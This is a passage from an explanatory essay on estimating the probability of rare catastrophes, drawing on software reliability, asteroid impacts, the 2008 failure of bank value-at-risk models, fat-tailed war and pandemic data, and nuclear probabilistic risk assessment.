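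Less serious failures are easier to test for. European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft allow one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A manufacturer can support that figure with 3,000 hours of running without such a failure, which takes about four months of continuous operation.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the case of flight-control programs for NASA. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing enough either. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the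 first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend held indefinitely, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

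Manufacturers therefore support the one-in-a-billion figure by analysing components and how they combine. Where this analysis is also impossible, the regulator doesn't insist on a number. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain cabin safety equipment because evacuations can start in so many ways that their "probability cannot be determined". The agency instead asks for specific design features or reliability tests.

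### Which years to count

Choosing *n* means choosing a reference class. Nobody has ever recorded a human extinction, so the rule can be applied to any stretch of human history:

| Period without an extinction | Years | 95% upper limit on the annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | about 300,000 | 0.001% |
| Since the first writing | about 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Since the first nuclear weapon | 81 | 3.6% |
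| Since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 53% |

The limits differ by a factor of about 50,000, although the arithmetic is correct in every row. The first row suits asteroids and supervolcanoes, which were as dangerous to the earliest humans as they are now. It does not suit nuclear war, because it would include almost 300,000 years before nuclear weapons existed. Even the last row covers too long a period for extinction by AI, because the systems of 2022 were much weaker than those of 2026.

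A clean record may not put a useful limit on the risk from a growing hazard. Suppose the rate at which disasters arrive doubles every year. After ten years the yearly rates add up to 1,023 times the first one (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 512), and the next year's rate is 1,024 times the first, so the eleventh year is about as dangerous as the first ten combined. If humanity had only a 5% chance of getting through those ten years, it has about a 5% chance of getting through the eleventh. Ten clean years therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of disaster in the next year, and neither can a hundred. If the hazard is stable, by the same standard, ten clean years rule out a yearly chance of disaster above 26%, and a hundred rule out one above 3%.

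Murray and colleagues mention an upper bound of this kind for AI. They find too little data on harm from AI systems to validate most risk models, but make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound. That bound applies to attackers with the tools available in those years.

A changing rate matters less when it changes slowly. According to *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (2025), layers of glass droplets in ancient rock suggest that large impacts were a few times to some tens of times as frequent between 2 and 3.5 billion years ago as they are now. Averaging over the Earth's whole history would therefore overstate the present rate, but a rate that changes over hundreds of millions of years is practically constant for the next century.

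For political events, people can disagree even about which kind of event to count. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Tetlock on forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Each class would give a different frequency, and choosing among them requires some idea of what causes the event, which counting alone cannot provide.

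### What survivors can't see

Extinction is also hard to study statistically because, if it had happened, nobody would be here to record it. Philosophers and astronomers call the resulting gap in the record the anthropic shadow.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrates the bias with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). To put numbers on the idea, suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life, each has a 50% chance of suffering a certain catastrophe over some long period, and one in ten of the civilisations struck survives. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets and leaves survivors on 50, so 550 planets still have historians. Only 50 of those 550, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Historians who pooled their records would put the chance at 9% when it was 50%. If the catastrophe killed everyone every time, they would find no cases, whatever the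 true rate.

Scholars disagree about how far to discount a clean record. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. He couldn't have observed any other outcome, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, we would be unlikely to exist if the rate of extinction were high, so our existence may be some evidence that it is low. On this view, ten years of survival count slightly against a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance in that time, though on the stricter view they aren't evidence either way.

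A record that doesn't depend on human survival avoids the dispute. The Moon's craters are such a record, and the Moon has been exposed to the same asteroids as the Earth. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares two impact rates for objects at least a kilometre wide. Telescope surveys imply that one hits the Earth about every 650,000 years. Crater counts imply that the Moon's rate is lower by a factor of 11.8 ± 1.8. The Earth is about 13.4 times as large a target, so the two rates agree within the error. If the Earth's record showed few impacts only because humans wouldn't have survived more, the Moon's craters should have shown a higher rate.

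### Asteroids and the use of physics

As *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains, observers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics allows them to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They do so with a power law, in which the rate *R* of impacts by objects wider than *D* falls steadily with size:

R(>D) = R(>D₀) × (D/D₀)⁻ᵇ

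*Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) uses this law to put twelve sets of impact records on a common scale. One set, from fireballs and low-frequency sound, implies that 0.28 objects wider than 10 metres hit the atmosphere each year. The slope *b* fitted to fireballs on Earth is 2.7, so each tenfold increase in width cuts the rate by a factor of about 500. Extrapolating two such steps, from 10 metres to a kilometre, gives one impact every 900,000 years, not far from the 650,000 years estimated from telescope observations. But a slope of 2.28, which the paper applies to flashes from impacts on the Moon, would give one every 130,000 years, so an extrapolation this long needs support from other evidence.

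The support comes from counting the asteroids themselves. Astronomers survey the objects that pass near the Earth, correct for the ones their telescopes miss, and calculate how often the orbits lead to a collision. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, generated five million simulated asteroids and followed them for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the chance per asteroid is

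3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ a year

They estimated that 22,800 real asteroids are wider than 140 metres, big enough to devastate a region. Multiplying that number by the impact rate per asteroid gives one impact about every 11,000 years. They gauged the uncertainty by calculating the result for two or four hits instead of three, but that range is too narrow. A count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the interval between impacts could be anywhere from 3,700 to 53,000 years.

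Nesvorný and colleagues' *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a much larger model of the same population, gives one impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years. Nugent and colleagues also collected older estimates. Ernst Öpik's from 1958, when astronomers knew of very few such objects, works out to one impact every 22,000 years. Some of the others differ more, and one from 1997 is about ten times as high. But decades of new discoveries have not overturned the early figures, and Nugent and colleagues infer that undiscovered asteroids probably move much like the known ones.

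Even for impacts, estimates of the rate conflict at small sizes. For objects wider than 10 metres, Cheng and Scolnic found that the rates observed on Earth were between 2 and 21 times those predicted by models. Comets missing from the models may account for part of the gap. The discrepancy concerns objects far too small to threaten civilisation, but it shows how wide a realistic error range can be, even for the best-understood catastrophic risk.

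Astronomers also have an advantage over the fire insurer because they can examine individual threats. They have found roughly half of the asteroids wider than 140 metres, and none of those has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the undiscovered half.

### How data corrected the number for 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, and automated systems soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of impact passed 1% in late January, when new measurements were arriving almost daily. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant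 Threat* (2025) reports that the probability reached 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and within a week of the peak to 0.004%. The European Space Agency (ESA) ran its own calculation, which peaked at 2.8%.

ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth usually rises before it collapses. Early measurements leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. If the strip is a hundred Earths long and every place on it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better measurements shorten the strip. As long as the Earth stays inside it, the chance rises, reaching about 3.1% when the strip is 32 Earths long. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to nearly zero.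 This drop doesn't show that the 3.1% was a mistake, because a forecaster who gives that chance should expect the threat to disappear about 97 times in 100.

People who remember earlier false alarms may prefer a different reference class. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) proposes judging a newly listed asteroid by how often impacts of its size occur and how often monitoring systems list new threats. If one such asteroid hits the Earth every 1,000 years and the systems list a hundred a year, only about one listing in 100,000 is real. This is a sensible starting point on the first day, when little else is known. It becomes less useful as measurements of the particular asteroid accumulate, because most listings never get near 3%. Apophis got near that level in 2004, but within days astronomers found older images of it in an archive and ruled out the impact. A more recent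 alert, for 2025 FA22, began at only 1 in 8,300 before observers ruled out an impact, according to *2024 YR4* (2026).

After observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025, 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. An outsider can reproduce that figure from the orbit data in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026). The uncertainty in the asteroid's position was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. Positions that would lead to a lunar impact filled a strip 2,630 km wide, about 10,000 km from the centre of the curve, and roughly 4% of the area under the curve lay over that strip. In February 2026 the telescope found the asteroid half a standard deviation from its predicted position, which was consistent with the stated uncertainty. The new data narrowed the uncertainty by a factor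 of 32 and showed that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The calculation for 2024 YR4 relies on a theory of gravity that astronomers test every night. Many other small probabilities depend on longer and less familiar chains of reasoning, any link of which may be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report can only give the probability of a catastrophe *X* on the assumption *A* that its own argument is sound. The full probability has a second term:

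P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and you give it only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, you still think the catastrophe very unlikely, at one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The added doubt could in principle lower the estimate, but the report's figure of one in a billion is already so close to zero that doubt can raise it far more than it can lower it.

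A 1 in 1,000 allowance for error is modest. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even serious work by experts can be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model.

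Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. They argued that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far higher than the risk estimate.

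After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety because of the anthropic shadow. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposed a bound that avoids this bias by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early, and the Earth formed rather late. The corrected risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

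Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published no probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster, but Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human reasoning is nearly reliable enough to support that figure. Their written analysis is more persuasive because its arguments back one another up. Several theories imply that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, black holes that lasted would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that got stuck in the Earth. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Adding another argument that could fail only for unrelated reasons reduces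 the chance that all the arguments are unsound.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from one in a million to two in a billion, so the size of the correction depends on a number that is at least as hard to support as the original estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* observes that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing false precision than for producing a replacement estimate. Someone who reports a risk of one in a billion has to explain why both unknown terms are tiny.

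Correcting for a small chance that the underlying argument is flawed hardly changes estimates in the middle of the scale. If Hubinger's 10% came from an argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the correction would change it by less than one percentage point. Estimates near 100% are as sensitive to this correction as those near zero. Suppose Yampolskiy's 99.99% rests on an argument with a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of doom is 10% if it is flawed. The overall chance of doom falls only to 99.1%, but the chance of escape rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110.

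## Fat tails, correlated losses and the failure of bank risk models in 2008

A bank can test a forecast of its trading losses the next day. Astronomers can't wait for a kilometre-wide asteroid to test their estimate of how often one hits. Large banks revalue their portfolios daily, which gives them about 250 observations a year, and they have price histories for most of what they trade. Few risks offer more repetition or data. The banks' models still failed in the financial crisis that began in 2007, because the data came from a calmer market and losses that had looked unrelated occurred together.

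### Value-at-risk

Most of these models produced a figure called value-at-risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period. For a one-day loss *L* and a probability of 1%:

P(L > VaR) = 0.01

If a bank's VaR is £10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three a year. Analysts call such a day an exceedance. The VaR is probably too low if there are far more than three exceedances a year, and probably too high if there are none for several years.

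The usual way to calculate VaR is historical simulation. The bank works out what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 800 trading days. It ranks the results, and the eighth-worst is roughly its VaR. This method needs no bell curve or other formula for the losses, but it does require tomorrow's market to resemble the last 800 days.

VaR began as a tool for managers. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced capital requirements for trading losses and let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed.

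### The record of five American banks

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), a Federal Reserve study, compared the daily VaRs of five large US banks with the banks' subsequent gains and losses. The data run from the early 2000s through the crisis, which the study dates from June 2007. The table gives the share of days on which losses exceeded VaR, which should have been 1%. The last column is for an alternative model that updates its estimate of volatility, the typical size of daily gains and losses, after every trading day.

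| Bank | Bank's VaR, before June 2007 | Bank's VaR, in the crisis | Updating model, in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | (record too short) | 2.7% | 3.1% |

In a year of 250 trading days, these crisis rates amount to 7 to 25 exceedances, compared with the expected two or three. Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had exceedance rates not significantly different from 1%, so they would have passed a check of the long-run average alone. Almost all the exceedances fell in the crisis, and they came in clusters, so a bank that had just had one bad day was likely to have another before it could rebuild its capital.

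The size of the losses was a separate problem, which exceedance rates don't measure. On Bank 2's worst day, its loss exceeded its VaR by about 38 times its average VaR for the crisis period.

Before the crisis, the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates were too high, partly because the banks' trading results included fees and commissions that the models left out. When markets became more volatile, the estimates took months to adjust. The banks used between one and five years of price history, about three on average, so calm days still made up most of the sample for a long time.

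The updating model, known as GARCH, reacts faster. It calculates tomorrow's variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) from today's variance and the square of today's surprise ε:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ + b₂ε²ₜ

Suppose b₀ is zero, b₁ is 0.9 and b₂ is 0.1, and a portfolio with a standard deviation of £1 million unexpectedly loses £5 million. Tomorrow's variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so the standard deviation rises to £1.84 million and VaR rises by about 84%. Under historical simulation, the same loss only adds one day to the bottom of the ranking, so VaR moves from the loss on the eighth-worst day to the loss on what had been the seventh-worst.

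The GARCH model used only each bank's past results, not its current positions, but it had fewer exceedances than four of the five banks' own models, with little clustering. Losses still exceeded its VaR two to three times as often as they should have, and its VaR rose too much after a single terrible day. A manager also can't use it to find out which positions are causing the danger.

O'Brien and Szerszeń note that Berkowitz and O'Brien had already found much the same pattern at six large banks around Russia's default in August 1998. In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the data and found that the banks' VaRs were again too high after the global financial crisis.

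### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund was down 27% since the start of the year. The bank's finance chief, David Viniar, blamed market moves of 25 standard deviations, which he said had happened "several days in a row".

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare a daily loss of 25 standard deviations would be if losses followed a normal distribution, the bell curve. A loss of three standard deviations should occur about once in three years, and one of five about once in 14,000 years. The expected wait for a loss of eight standard deviations is longer than the age of the universe, and for 25 it is about 10¹³⁵ years. Commentators at the time had put the wait for a 25-standard-deviation loss at 100,000 years, which is too short by a factor of about 10¹³⁰.

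A number like that is evidence against the model that produced it. Suppose that in July 2007 an investor had been 99.9999% sure that the bell curve was right, and had assigned the remaining one-in-a-million probability to a theory on which such losses happen one day in 10,000. After a single 25-standard-deviation day, Bayes' theorem would put the odds in favor of the second theory at more than 10¹²⁷ to 1. Taleb (1997), then an options trader, had made this argument ten years earlier in *Against Value-at-Risk*. He pointed to a series of market moves of between 7 and 30 standard deviations and argued that any test would reject the model because such moves were too unlikely under it.

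Part of the fault may lie in an outdated standard deviation. If volatility has risen fivefold since the bank last measured it, a move of five current standard deviations looks like 25 old ones, and can do so several days in a row. Viniar's successor made a similar remark in January 2015, calling a jump in the Swiss franc "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move", according to Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements*. Switzerland's central bank had been capping the franc's value against the euro for more than three years. The small daily changes in that period reflected the cap and gave no information about what would happen when the central bank removed it.

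### When the average of past losses misleads

The other part of the fault is the shape of the curve. In a power law, the kind of curve that astronomers use for asteroid sizes, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α

where *x₀* is the point at which the power law begins and the tail exponent α sets how fast large losses become rare. A normal tail shrinks ever faster as losses grow, but a power law with an exponent of 3 cuts the chance by the same factor of eight every time the loss doubles. The table compares the two, assuming that they agree on losses of three standard deviations.

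| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Normal tail: once in | Power law with α = 3: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 110 years |
| 25 | 10¹³⁵ years | 1,700 years |

Dowd and colleagues dismissed fat tails as an excuse for Goldman, since moving the decimal point in the event's probability a hundred places would still leave it impossibly rare. That is true of tails slightly fatter than a normal distribution's, but this power law moves the decimal point more than 130 places. One fund should then see such a loss once in 1,700 years, which makes it unremarkable across an industry with thousands of funds. The power law doesn't explain several such days in a row, though, unless losses on different days also depend on one another.

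The exponent also determines whether an average means anything. The mean of a power law is

E(X) = x₀ × α/(α − 1)

but only if α is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the sum behind the formula grows without limit and no finite mean exists. The variance is finite only if α is greater than 2. Below that, there is no true standard deviation to measure losses in.

If the tail exponent is 0.5 and the smallest loss is 1, one loss in 100 will exceed 10,000. An analyst with 100 records should expect about one loss of that size, which alone adds at least 100 to the average. With 1,000 records, she should expect about one above a million, which adds at least 1,000. The average keeps rising as she gathers more data, and her records understate the risk until the next huge loss arrives.

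*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates fat tails with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average of 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Somebody measuring people in random order would record a long run of tiny people and probably conclude that giants do not exist.

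### Ten loans and one shock

Bankers usually guard against large losses by spreading their money, which works if the losses are independent. If a bank has ten loans, each with a 5% chance of default this year, and the defaults are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now add a 1% chance of a shock, such as a collapse in the local housing market, that sinks all ten. To keep each loan's total risk at 5%, the chance of default *q* in a year without the shock has to satisfy

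0.01 + 0.99q = 0.05

which makes *q* about 4.04%.

| | Independent loans | Loans with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defaults | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no defaults | 60% | 66% |
| Chance of three or more | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Chance of all ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

The chance of total loss is now a hundred billion times higher, but an analyst who studied the loans one at a time would find no change. In most years the second portfolio looks safer. The bank has a 90% chance of going ten years without the shock, and during that time it should see a default rate of about 4%. Engineers face the same problem with backup systems that share a weakness, as do insurers whose clients all rely on the same AI model.

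Lenders knew before 2007 that defaults were correlated. To allow for it, many used a copula, a formula that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. The Gaussian copula, which the analyst David Li proposed for credit risk in 2000, takes its link from the bell curve. Each loan has a hidden score, and it defaults if the score falls in, say, the lowest 5%. For two loans with default chances *u* and *v*:

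P(both default) = Φρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a score, and Φρ is the joint bell curve for two scores with correlation ρ.

In the example with the shock, any two loans default together 1.16% of the time. A Gaussian copula with ρ at about 0.48 reproduces that figure, but it puts the chance that all ten default at about 1 in 4,000, when the true chance is 1 in 100. An analyst could fit the copula perfectly to every pair of loans and still underestimate the chance that all ten default by a factor of 40. Banks used such formulas to price the safest slices of large bundles of loans, and the owners of those slices lost money only if a great many loans failed together.

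What the Gaussian copula lacks is tail dependence. This is the chance that one asset has an extreme result given that another has an equally extreme one, as "extreme" comes to mean rarer and rarer events:

λ = lim P(V ≤ u | U ≤ u), as u → 0

For a Gaussian copula, the tail dependence λ is zero whenever the correlation ρ is below 1. With ρ at 0.48, if one loan's score is in its worst 5%, the other's is too about 23% of the time. For the worst 0.1%, that falls to about 5%. In markets, dependence tends to strengthen in a crash. GlobalCapital's *VALUE-AT-RISK AND MARKET CRASHES* observes that nearly all assets then fall together. The Basel Committee later acknowledged that banks had estimated the benefits of diversification from pre-crisis data, and that these benefits disappeared in the crisis.

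### When everyone sells at once

The shock to the ten loans came from outside, but financial institutions can also cause shocks themselves. Khandani and Lo studied the week before Viniar's remark, when some of the most consistently profitable funds that traded by computer model lost heavily. By the following week, the press was reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month. In later work, Khandani and Lo noted that the damage seemed concentrated among funds with similar strategies. They proposed that a large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, moving prices against every fund with a similar portfolio and forcing those funds to sell too.

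In its own report on the episode, Goldman also blamed forced selling in a thin market and found no bad news about the companies concerned, according to The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). The danger depended on how many funds held the same shares with borrowed money. Share prices don't record that, so even a longer price history would not have revealed the risk.

The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that, before the 2008 crisis, the rules for bank risk models assumed any bank could sell or hedge its positions within ten days without affecting prices. This assumption is reasonable for one bank in a normal week, but in the crisis many banks held similar positions and could not exit them.

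Some critics go further and blame VaR itself. If volatility doubles, VaR doubles, so a bank at its limit has to halve its positions, and its sales make the market even more volatile. The evidence for this spiral is weaker. The finance professor Philippe Jorion looked for it in the turmoil of 1998 and found no evidence of it, according to *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002). The banks' VaRs in O'Brien and Szerszen's data rose together during the 2008 crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82, but they rose over months, which is probably too slow to drive a panic that unfolds in days.

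### What VaR was for

Defenders of VaR reply that nobody should have expected it to describe the worst losses. It marks the point where the worst 1% of days begins, and a bank needs other tools, such as stress tests, for losses beyond that point. In his 1997 debate with Taleb, Jorion similarly proposed supplementing VaR, while Taleb wanted to suspend it. VaR also has the merit, rare among estimates of catastrophe, that anyone with a bank's daily results can refute it.

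This is a fair defence of VaR as a description of ordinary bad days, but it is much weaker when VaR determines how much capital a bank must hold. If the chance of the shock in the loan example falls from 1% to 0.9%, while each loan's total risk stays at 5%, the 99% VaR becomes three loans. That is the same as if the loans were independent, although the bank will lose all ten about once in 111 years. If the riskier portfolio pays slightly more, a manager who has to hold capital only against VaR has a strong incentive to choose it. The Basel Committee concluded that VaR had created this kind of incentive.

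The usual remedy is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases:

ES = (1/0.01) × ∫ VaRₚ dp, for p from 0 to 0.01

where VaRₚ is the loss that the bank exceeds with probability *p*. For the independent loans it is 3.1 loans, and for those with the 0.9% shock it is 9.4. In January 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) announced that expected shortfall would replace VaR in its rules for trading risk.

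Expected shortfall measures the right thing, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of losses the bank has rarely or never seen. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for bank 2 using four versions of the updating model. Before the crisis, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 in the study's standardised units. During the crisis, when the bank most needed precise estimates, they ranged from 3 to 10.

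The new rules partly account for this limit. A bank must exclude markets with too few observable prices from its expected-shortfall model and hold capital against them under a separate requirement. Some banks, including UBS and the Bank of Montreal, have chosen the regulators' standard formula over their own models, according to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Regulators have since moved to relax the rules, but Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect banks to use their own models only slightly more.

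### The tails of wars and pandemics

Researchers have also fitted power laws to wars and pandemics, which have much sparser records. Clauset examined the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The 51 with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, which is too low for a finite mean. New wars began at a steady rate of about one every two years.

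Clauset used these results to test the "long peace", the idea that large wars became rarer after the Second World War. Nineteen wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. In simulated histories where the risk never changed, a stretch that peaceful occurred 62% of the time. The pattern would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of change. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

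That 43% depends on the assumption that the danger has stayed the same, which five large wars in 64 years can't establish any more than they can establish a decline. Clauset accepts that some change may have occurred and rules out only a dramatic one.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar verdict on the long peace from 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. On average, 93 years separated conflicts that killed at least five million people, so a few decades without one tell us little. Their tail exponent, about 0.65, again implies an infinite mean. But no war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean has to be finite. To deal with this, they stretch the scale of deaths *Y* so that the world's population *H* moves out to infinity:

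Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where *L* is the smallest conflict they count. With a population of 7.2 billion, ten million deaths stay at almost exactly ten million, but seven billion become about 26 billion. They fit a power law to the stretched figures and then convert the result back. For conflicts above their threshold, this gives a mean of 37 million deaths, scaled to the population of 2015. The average in the historical record is 18 million.

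Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. For those that killed more than 200,000 people, the estimated mean was 20 million deaths, against a recorded average of 14 million. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, shows how such a tail can arise from quite ordinary uncertainty about growth. If an outbreak grows from *L* to *X* = *L*eʳ, and the total growth *r* has an exponential distribution with rate α, then

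P(X > x) = P(r > ln(x/L)) = (L/x)^α

which is a power law. Moderate uncertainty about how fast a disease spreads therefore becomes extreme uncertainty about how many people it kills.

The physicist Álvaro Corral disputes the fit in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the mean is finite. Data simulated from this distribution passed the graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept changing with the cut-off. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate also does not settle whether the mean is infinite. They put 1/α at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so two standard errors either side run from about 0.6 to 2.7,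 and any value below 1 gives a finite mean.

The choice of curve affects the estimate far less than uncertainty about the exponent does. Given an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb's best estimates imply a chance of about 1 in 260 that it kills a billion, while Corral's log-normal implies about 1 in 400. Moving 1/α across its error range, with the other parameter fixed, changes the chance from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 140,000. Even that range depends on treating a plague in ancient Athens and a pandemic in an age of air travel and vaccines as draws from the same distribution.

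## Building a probability from smaller steps

Analysts can fit a curve to the records of past wars and epidemics. American officials had no comparable records when they set out in 1972 to estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown. By 1975, the country's commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. Applied to that history, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% a year for each reactor. That limit would allow more than one meltdown a year across the 100 reactors expected by about 1980.

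Pumps, valves and power lines break down often enough for engineers to count the failures. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses these counts to estimate the chance that a whole system will fail by combining the chances of the smaller failures that lead to it.

### A reactor with two backup pumps

A hypothetical reactor loses its outside power supply once in ten years. Its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so two diesel pumps draw cooling water from a tank through a single valve. Either pump is enough on its own. If no water arrives, the staff have a few hours to connect a fire engine before the core melts.

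An event tree starts from something going wrong and follows what happens next, with a branch wherever a safeguard either works or fails. For the power cut it has three endings:

| After the power cut | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backup cooling works | 99.98% | No damage |
| Backup cooling fails, but the staff connect the fire engine in time | 0.02% × 90% = 0.018% | No damage |
| Backup cooling fails, and the staff are too late | 0.02% × 10% = 0.002% | Core melts |

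The 0.02% comes from a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Backup cooling fails if pump A *and* pump B fail, *or* if the valve sticks. Suppose each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve 1 time in 10,000. Then

P(both pumps fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(cooling fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0002

A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the failure. Here there are two, the failure of both pumps and a stuck valve on its own. The list is useful even without numbers, because it shows that a single stuck valve can cause the failure even when both pumps work.

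With one power cut every ten years, the chance of a meltdown is 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year, or 1 in 500,000, which can be calculated without ever observing a meltdown.

### When backups fail together

The 1 in 10,000 for the two pumps assumes that they fail independently. But the same mechanic may have serviced both, or the same bad fuel may be in both tanks. This is common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly separate safeguards through one shared cause. A simple way to allow for it is to suppose that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that stop both pumps. If *p* is the chance that one pump fails,

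P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

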